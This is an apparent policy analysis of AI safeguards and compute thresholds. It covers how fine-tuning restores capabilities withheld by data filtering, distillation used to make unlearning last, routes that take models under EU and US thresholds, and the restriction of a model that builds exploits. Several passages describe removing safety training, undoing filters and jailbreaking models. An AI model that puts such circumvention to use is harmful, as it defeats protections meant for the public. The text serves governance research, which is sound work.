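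The same run on a model the size of Llama 2-Chat 70B would need about ten times the compute and cost about $500, compared with $200 to remove that model's safety training. Filtering is therefore the stronger protection, but attackers could still afford to undo it. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimate that a suitable dataset is available, and add that some actors may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model at all. Data and skill are likely to be bigger obstacles than cost.

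Later work has looked for filters that are harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, withheld medical knowledge, another harmless stand-in, from models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At that size, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to undo the filtering of whole documents as to undo a standard unlearning method. When only the medical tokens were removed and the rest of each document stayed in the training data, the attacker needed 13 times as many tokens as for the unlearning method.

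In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with something like unlearning during pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

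| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, restoring the withheld capability took 20 times as much fine-tuning after suppression as after document filtering alone, and suppression did very little harm to general ability. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging for a method meant for much larger models. However, the attacker still needs very little compute. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one H100 processor could do in under a minute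 at the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume. With longer fine-tuning, the suppressed models also lost their lead over token filtering on medical questions.

These token counts are far smaller than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve as soon as the model learns the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts, which a model can learn only from training data that includes them. Anyone citing a figure for how much fine-tuning a filter withstands needs to say which kind of test produced it.

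Another approach lets the model learn the sensitive material but confines it to particular weights, which the developer deletes before release. When *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this, further training restored the deleted knowledge slowly. Maiwald and colleagues observe that a developer could get two models from one training run this way, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

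Maiwald's team also ran its own experiment on models that read protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and their preferred safeguard is filtering the training data. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly affected them elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the withheld data then restored nearly all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, at a cost the team puts at $47 to $79.

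Larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover the withheld capability, so a filter on a much larger model might be a substantial obstacle. But the evidence on scale is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more fine-tuning as a share of pretraining, while Rathi and Radford had found that larger language models needed less. All of these experiments used models far smaller than GLM-5.3.

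### Distillation as a way to make unlearning last

A model trained to unlearn a subject can behave almost exactly like one that never learned it and still have the knowledge in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with a small model trained on English and Korean and another trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

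The researchers also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The hidden knowledge had been in the bilingual model's original weights, and the outputs used for training could not pass it on.

Distillation may make unlearning last longer. A developer applies unlearning to a finished model, the teacher, and then distils it into a student model with random starting weights. The student learns the abilities the teacher still shows, but not those that unlearning has suppressed. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, students were much slower to relearn the removed skill than models that had only gone through unlearning. Some were nearly as slow as models trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depends on how well the unlearning worked. One method damaged the teacher's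 addition and subtraction but left some multiplication intact, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They set the student's starting weights to

*θ* = (1 − α)*θ*ₛ + αβ*N*

where *θ*ₛ is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the student is simply the unlearned model, with its hidden knowledge intact. As α rises, less of the original survives and the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It also needed labels on only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas a filter has to judge every document.

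Distillation strengthens a control here, although it usually helps people get round one. Developers who already distil their large models into smaller ones to save money could add an unlearning step beforehand and publish only the student. The main experiments used very small models, of about 100 million weights in the language tests, but the method also made unlearning more durable on a more realistic test of weapons-related knowledge. It protects only the student, so the developer has to secure the original weights, which still have the capability. Someone who already has the right data can also restore the capability by fine-tuning the student, as with a filtered model.

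### Restricting the data itself

In all the attacks on filtered models, the researchers already had the missing data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on a collection of 24,453 documents that its makers share only with people who register for it. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences they used. Cheap compute wouldn't help an attacker who couldn't get the data, so a filter and a restriction on the data are much more effective together than either is alone.

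The developers of the biology models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left viral data out of their training sets, but other people could still download it. Maiwald and colleagues write that most of the relevant protein data is in the public domain. Another team later fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded data and improved some of the abilities that the developers had tried to limit. Nobody knows how much of the lost ability came back, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare the fine-tuned model with.

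Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Bloomfield and others to control access to the most sensitive pathogen data. Their own results give it some support. When they withheld only some viral families, the models did worse mainly on those families, so a narrow restriction need not make a model useless for related research. But it also wouldn't protect anything beyond the families it covers. Such a rule would probably work best on unpublished data, because it can't remove copies that people already have.

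### When a model can regenerate the missing data

An attacker who can't obtain a withheld dataset might use another model to write a replacement. A model can restate information from its training data, combine it in new ways and pass on what it learned from a teacher model, but it can't supply the result of a measurement nobody has made. How much this limits an attacker depends heavily on the kind of knowledge.

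Textbook knowledge is the easiest to replace, since a capable model trained on unfiltered text will know much of it. If that model is open-weight, people can easily remove its refusals. An attacker still has to ask for the material piece by piece and catch the mistakes, but could instead collect the textbooks. Filtering out this knowledge therefore protects best if every developer of a strong open-weight model does it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

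It is hard to tell whether the replacement has worked. O'Brien's team tried to strengthen their filter by training models on false versions of the withheld documents, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They expected lower test scores, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because biological-sounding text helped the models guess. Attackers and regulators therefore can't take a better score as proof that synthetic documents have restored real knowledge.

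Working code is different because a computer can check it. A developer can have a model write thousands of programs, run them all and keep the ones that work. The resulting dataset can contain solutions no teacher knew, because running a program is a kind of measurement, and one that takes very little effort. Z.ai relied on this when it had agents build practice tasks for GLM-5.3. It accepted an automatic grader's results only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or unfinished one.

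The checks are not perfect. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article from an Italian technology company, describes an exploit-building benchmark on which models often reached the goal through a different software flaw from the one intended. Depending on the model, between 36 and 83 per cent of successes used the intended flaw. This matters to someone measuring a particular skill, but much less to an attacker collecting training examples, since an exploit that uses a different flaw still works. Withholding a dataset of code would probably do little more than add to a capable developer's computing time and engineering work.

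Laboratory results are the hardest data to replace. A model can predict what an experiment would show, but if the prediction is wrong, a second model trained on it will learn the error, and someone will have to do the experiment to find it because more text won't reveal it. The protein models partly support this, because they needed data from a viral family to predict its sequences well and didn't readily learn to do so from other families.

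Fine-tuning on related data can restore part of the capability lost to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter was not meant to withhold. This closed 63 per cent of the gap between the filtered model and the unfiltered model's original score on one benchmark, and 33 per cent on another. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still scored higher, so the withheld data still improved performance. These results come from a single model design, and they measure how well a model predicts properties of proteins, not whether it could help anyone do harm.

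Developers may not need to repeat an experiment that someone else has already run. A model trained on restricted measurements can give approximate versions of them to anyone who can query it, and that person could train a student model on the answers. A government that restricts a laboratory dataset would therefore also have to control access to the models trained on it.

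## Compute thresholds and the models that fall beneath them

Most compute thresholds determine which developers must test their models, publish safety plans and report to a government. Unlike licences for weights and filters on training data, these thresholds don't keep a capability from anyone. A developer below the threshold has none of those duties, even if its model can do everything that worried the lawmakers.

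### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in late 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, as a guide | In force | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Notifying the Commission, testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents, security |
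| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publishing safety information, reporting critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Reporting training runs and safety tests to the government |

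According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training starts. The developer can use evidence such as benchmark scores to try to rebut the presumption that such a model is among the most advanced. It can't avoid the duties by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of fulfilling them.

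California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases the model and normally has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed also covered some distilled models.

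The revoked US order set a separate, much lower compute threshold for biology models. Its drafters evidently thought that a narrow but dangerous skill might take a thousandth of the compute of a general one.

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a few weeks later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

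*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said in April that the AI Act's compute threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

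### Estimating a model's training compute

As a formula, the usual rule of thumb for training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Running a finished model involves only the prediction, so it takes about 2*N* operations per token.

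Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token. The draft guidelines in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) explain in a footnote that the relevant number for these models is the number of weights active at each step, not the total.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of processors by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The last number is easy to get wrong. The pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the first formula. If its processors were H100s, they could have done about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time at their advertised peak speed, so they achieved roughly 30 per cent of it. Someone who assumed 50 per cent, as the Commission does in its examples, would have overestimated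 the total by about 65 per cent, well outside the 30 per cent margin the guidelines ask for.

### A student model with 32 billion weights

The larger of DeepSeek's Qwen students shows how much depends on what a regulator counts. Fine-tuning 32 billion weights on 6.4 billion tokens takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is about one eight-thousandth of the EU's higher threshold. But the student didn't start from random weights. Its base model had been trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which took

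6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The base model therefore accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the total, which is still only about a third of 10²⁵.

Generating the training data with the teacher model, R1, also took compute. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so generating 6.4 billion tokens took about 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10⁹), or 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even if DeepSeek discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the figure would rise only to 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

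| What the regulator counts | Total (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.001 × 10²⁴ | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning and the base model's training | 3.457 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| The same, plus the teacher's writing of the data | 3.458 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| The same, with nine in ten answers discarded | 3.462 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| The same, plus the teacher's own pretraining | 6.75 × 10²⁴ | 67% |

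Counting the compute used to generate the data hardly changes the answer. For that compute to take the student past 10²⁵ FLOP, R1 would have had to generate about 88 trillion tokens, nearly 14,000 times as many as the student was trained on. Distillation takes little compute because the teacher's developer has already done the compute-intensive part, which is training the teacher.

The last row adds the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the student still falls below the threshold. But if the teacher had been above 10²⁵ FLOP, counting its training would put all its students above 10²⁵ too, including one small enough to run on a phone.

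### Four routes under a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses fine-tuning, reuse of existing models, model expansion and extra computation when a model is used. If a law counts only the developer's own training run, the total for a model fine-tuned from someone else's weights leaves out nearly all the computation used to make it.

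Reuse includes distillation and two related reinforcement learning methods. In kickstarting, a student model trains on a task and is also rewarded for matching a teacher model, and the developer reduces this second reward as the student improves. In reincarnation, the developer uses an older model's behaviour or recorded attempts to train a new model, so that the new model doesn't have to learn everything by trial and error.

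Model expansion turns a trained model into a larger one, for instance by duplicating some of its layers, and then continues training. If a developer expands the 32-billion-weight base model to 64 billion weights and trains it on another 2 trillion tokens, the new training takes about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model of that size from scratch on 18 trillion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times as much. The expanded model may not be as good, but the developer has a strong head start that is left out if only the new run's compute is counted.

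The last route needs no additional training. A model can reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem, or work in a group with other copies of itself. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can do more computation when it is used. These figures are illustrative, and the reduction surely varies between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when there is an easy way to recognise a correct one, such as checking whether a program runs.

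Extra attempts take little computation compared with training. If the 32-billion-weight student writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, a hundred attempts at one problem take about 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A hundred attempts at each of a million problems would take less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train its base model. None of the thresholds reviewed in *Beyond Training* includes this computation. However, Barnett notes that a dangerous amount of it might require a large cluster that governments could already be watching.

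### Thresholds that go out of date

Developers also fall below compute thresholds without trying to, because training methods improve. Even at the lowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in late 2026. A regulator who wanted to keep covering that capability would have to lower the threshold.

But the largest training runs have grown at the same time. Ansari cites research that found that the compute used to train frontier models was doubling about every six months. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in three years, and a regulator wanting to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise the threshold. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically.

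The Commission's guidelines on the EU's law say that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level and that the bar should rise as models improve. Raising the compute threshold would fit that aim and spare many developers whose models are no longer exceptional. It would also exempt models that are just as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023. A single threshold can't rise with the frontier and also fall as dangerous capabilities come to require less compute, so a government worried about both needs at least two rules.

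Some important models are below 10²⁵ FLOP or close to it. R1's base model used about a third of that. Z.ai said in early 2026 that it had trained GLM-5, the first model in the series that led to GLM-5.3, on 28.5 trillion tokens with 40 billion active weights. By the formula, that pretraining took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills put it near the best models in the world, could be above or below the threshold, depending on how much compute the later training added.

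*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes that regulators run a broad set of capability tests on new models and lower the compute threshold if one reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. Regulators would use the tests to set the threshold but not to decide whether a particular model was covered, because Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that any test can catch every danger. They want to halt dangerous training runs, so they would leave a wide safety margin. Even so, the adjustment comes after someone has trained the more efficient model. If its developer has published the weights, the lower threshold applies only to later models.

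### How the EU counts reused work

The EU addresses the first three routes mainly by counting compute cumulatively. A developer must add up the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A developer that starts from existing weights or merges several models must also include the compute used to train those weights.

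| Route | What the EU count includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The original training and the new training | Nothing substantial |
| Distillation | The student's base model, its fine-tuning and the generation of private data | The teacher's training and the generation of public data |
| Merging or expansion | The training behind all the weights used | Nothing substantial |
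| More computation in use | Nothing | All of it |

Cumulative counting raises the 32-billion-weight student's total from 1.2 × 10²¹ to about 3.5 × 10²⁴, which is still under the 10²⁵ threshold. The rule would catch a student built on a base model that was already close to the threshold. It also prevents the easiest way of evading the threshold, which would be to split one long training run into several and report them separately.

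A developer must count the operations used to generate synthetic training data, including any answers it discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. Public data is exempt because nobody can reliably tell synthetic text from the rest of the web. The same student would therefore have a slightly lower total if somebody had first posted R1's answers online. The exemption does no harm here because so little compute is involved, but it could matter more for a model pretrained on many trillions of synthetic tokens.

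A developer that collects answers through another company's API also has a practical problem, because it would need to know how many weights the teacher model uses per token, which American companies rarely disclose. Developers who used fake accounts to get those answers are also unlikely to declare them.

The Commission expressly excludes the compute used to train the teacher, the only item that could have brought the student close to the threshold. If it were included, a company that trained a small customer-service model on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would have to count all of the frontier model's compute, and so would anyone whose web data happened to include such answers. The total would then be a poor guide to what the new model could do. But because of the exclusion, the EU's count reflects the resources a developer used and little of the knowledge its model gained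 from the teacher.

### The one-third rule for modified models

The EU also uses a compute threshold to decide who is responsible when one company changes another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company making the change normally becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the change uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission expects a change that large to alter the model's capabilities or risks significantly.

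For the student, a third of the base model's compute is about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning used roughly a thousandth of that. Because the number of weights stays the same, the rule in effect compares numbers of training tokens. A company would have to train this model on more than 6 trillion further tokens to become its provider, and DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion.

If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model like this one, that is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, still 27 times what the fine-tuning used.

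The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and calls the rule primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as an advantage because most companies can adapt a model without taking on a provider's duties. That is reasonable for the thousands of companies that fine-tune a model on their own paperwork. But the threshold is a very weak test for changes in dangerous capability, because some of the changes described earlier, such as removing safeguards or restoring filtered knowledge, use a tiny fraction of the original compute.

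The cumulative count and the one-third rule also leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold. But the second company has added less than a third of the original compute, so it doesn't become the provider, and the first company's model never passed 10²⁵. Under the Commission's indicative rule, apparently nobody would have the extra duties unless the Commission used its separate power to designate a model on other grounds.

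The Commission treats a developer's changes to its own model differently. Everything the developer does after the large pretraining run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so its duties continue through every later version. If GLM-5.2 had been above the threshold, Z.ai couldn't have treated GLM-5.3 as a new and unregulated model, and would have had to keep assessing the risks as the model's hacking skills grew.

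This is stricter than the AI Office's April 2025 draft, which would have treated a developer's later version as a distinct model if the changes used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold. Under the thresholds proposed then, a third was about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the basic duties and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. The student's fine-tuning would have been below both.

California's law limits responsibility in a similar way. It counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning toward a model's total, but a company is a frontier developer only if the compute it used itself meets the 10²⁶ threshold. A company that downloaded a covered model and fine-tuned it with little compute would not qualify.

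### Hooker's criticism and the first-filter defence

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a rule based on it is shortsighted. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023, which Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. A threshold between those two figures would have covered only Falcon, the weaker model.

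Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) likewise cites growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Thresholds could also affect developers' incentives. Many financial rules depend on a bank's size, and companies generally want to grow anyway. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that compute, by contrast, is a cost developers already want to cut, so a threshold gives them one more reason to find ways of using less. For most developers, saving money on hardware is probably a much stronger motive than avoiding paperwork, but a company planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP might well trim it to stay under a 10²⁵ threshold.

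In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but defend it as the best available way to find models that deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with capability, is easy to measure early, and can in principle be verified by outsiders. They think a threshold should serve only as a first filter, and that evaluations and risk assessments should then determine what a developer must do to make a model safe.

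Compute thresholds are also useful because they exempt the models below them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls thresholds the best tool for limiting the burden of AI regulation. A rule that applied to every model would require thousands of small developers to prove that their models were harmless. The article responded to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had questioned whether a law should depend on a training run's cost and size instead of a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

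Hooker and her opponents both think compute predicts risk imperfectly, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Her Falcon example compares models trained a year apart, but compute is a better guide among models of the same generation, whose developers have similar methods. A first filter aimed at the frontier mostly has to distinguish between new models. The strongest developers also want to use as much compute as they can get, so few will stay below 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid a safety report.

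The defence is much weaker if the filter is supposed to find every model with a particular dangerous skill. The 32-billion-weight student would never reach the closer examination that Heim and Koessler recommend, because the filter wouldn't flag it. Their argument also doesn't apply to a ban on training above a certain amount of compute, such as the one Barnett proposes, because there the threshold is itself the control, and every efficient model trained beneath it is a failure of that control.

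### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to regulate a capability by counting operations. During the 1990s it required licences to export computers above a certain speed, because officials feared that other countries would use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It defined a supercomputer as a machine above 195 MTOPS until 1994, when it raised the threshold to 1,500.

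From 1996 the limit depended on the country. For a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, a company needed a licence to sell a machine above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer, or above 2,000 to a military one. The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, roughly as fast as ordinary computers were improving. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for the home and office, exceeded the military limit.

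Even without faster chips, a buyer who couldn't get a licence for one fast computer could buy many slower ones that needed no licence and link them together. In 1994 two NASA researchers, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, connected 16 ordinary personal computers into a single system called Beowulf and showed that it could do scientific work that normally required a much more expensive machine. Others soon built larger clusters in the same way. In December 2000 GAO reported that controls on individual machines were ineffective because countries of concern could reach the same performance by clustering.

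Officials had tried to account for this. A 1995 study for the government by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart advised that a limit made sense only above the performance foreign buyers could obtain anyway, and only if important military work needed machines faster than that. The Diffusion Rule followed much the same reasoning 30 years later by tying its threshold for weights to the best open-weight model.

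The limits must have delayed some buyers, even though the government repeatedly raised them. A cluster was harder to program than a supercomputer and did badly on problems whose parts had to exchange data constantly. American manufacturers also lobbied for higher limits because they were losing sales, so the increases reflected commercial interests as well as technical considerations.

The closest parallel in AI is controls on chips. Splitting a training run across several small clusters doesn't reduce its total number of operations, so a developer can't legally avoid a training threshold the way buyers avoided the limit on single machines. Distillation is more like what those buyers did, because it builds a restricted capability from unrestricted parts.

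Updating the limit was also slow. Under a 1997 law, a higher limit could take effect only 180 days after the president notified Congress, and at the pace of the time ordinary computers became about a third faster in that period. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law, but the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The compute used to train the largest models doubles in six months at the rate Ansari cites.

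## How much time a control buys: measured lags and the 2026 order on two named models

How much a six-month wait for a new threshold matters depends on the lag between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its appearance in a freely available one. Analysts can estimate this lag in advance from the falling cost of training, or measure it afterwards by giving open and closed models the same tests. For hacking skills in 2026, cost-based estimates put the lag at years for most actors, but the measured lag was only about four to seven months.

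### A formula for delay

Suppose that re-deriving a capability costs *C* today, that an actor can spend *B*, and that the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*ᵗ. The actor can afford the capability once that equals *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*) years.

If a capability costs $100 million and its cost falls threefold a year, an actor with $1 million must wait ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years, to afford it. If distillation cuts today's cost to $10 million, the wait falls to 2.1 years.

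If training costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold saving from distillation brings forward the date when an actor can afford to train the model by ln(10)/ln(*g*) years, whatever the actor's budget. That is 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year, but under seven months if they fall sixtyfold. So a government gains less time by stopping distillation when training costs are falling faster.

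Those numbers were illustrative. California's law begins to apply at runs of 10²⁶ operations. At the speed of the Olmo 3 run and the same $2 per processor-hour, a run of that size would cost about $184 million, which can serve as a current value of *C*. This estimate agrees with Toner's figure of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for an advanced model.

The rate of decline is harder to estimate. Barnett cites estimates of a factor of 3 to 60 a year, but these cover only better algorithms, and cheaper chips would speed the decline further. The image classifier in Pilz and colleagues' example became about 3.8 times cheaper to train each year. That figure includes cheaper chips, but it comes from much smaller models and ends in 2021.

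| Budget | Wait if costs fall 3-fold a year | 3.8-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 million | 2.4 years | 2.0 years | 0.7 years |
| $1 million | 4.7 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| $10,000 | 8.9 years | 7.4 years | 2.4 years |

The largest budget is roughly what pretraining Z.ai's GLM-5 would have cost at the same price and speed. If distillation cut the cost to a fifth, in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, each wait in the first column would shrink by about a year and a half, and each wait in the last column by less than five months.

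The formula leaves out several factors. A developer also needs engineers, data and chips, which it may not be allowed to buy, and time to finish a project after it can afford one. But it may need less money than the first developer spent if, for example, it wants only the model's hacking skills and doesn't have to reproduce the rest.

The most important omission is the release of weights, since everyone can use a model once one developer publishes its weights. How long the public waits therefore depends on the richest developer willing to publish, and the small budgets in the table hardly matter.

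Z.ai is one such developer. CAISI notes that its revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. If a company can already afford the work, *C*/*B* is no more than one and the formula gives no wait. Any lag must then come from the time needed to learn the methods, gather the data and train the model, which the formula does not include.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

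Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company let selected organisations use the model for defence under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic was placing an artifact-tied control on its own product.

Anthropic was worried mainly about exploits. Epoch AI warns against confusing finding a weakness in software with building an exploit for it. AI models had been good at finding flaws for some time, but Anthropic reported that its earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times.

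*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview did on harder tests that outside researchers soon built. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, a model gets an old version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, together with the patch that fixed one of its flaws. It then has 300 turns to build the most powerful attack it can. A program checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview reached that last achievement on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the public leaderboard reached it, on two flaws, and it had specialised software to help.

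ExploitGym is broader, covering 898 flaws in many programs, and has a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted on 22 May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. They evidently saw the restriction as a way to gain time and didn't expect it to contain the capability.

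OpenAI also had such a model in April, GPT-5.5, and released it to the public with safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen. When CAISI tested both models with most safeguards off, GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of hacking puzzles (70.5 per cent to 65.6) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7 to 57.2). So the capability that Anthropic was withholding and nobody could buy elsewhere was mainly the most advanced exploit building.

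### The order of 12 June

In June Anthropic released two further models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, shortly after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including those living in the United States, could use either model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were American.

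The government didn't publish the letter. Anthropic said the government was concerned about reported jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards, and that these were minor and common to other models (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Amazon had raised the problem and that the administration thought Anthropic hadn't taken it seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that a letter of this kind doesn't need the agreement of the other departments that review export licences.

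Four members of Congress (2026) sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In one that is central to the re-derivation argument, they asked whether the worrying capability was unique to these models or also present in others still in public use, including open-weight ones, and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard.

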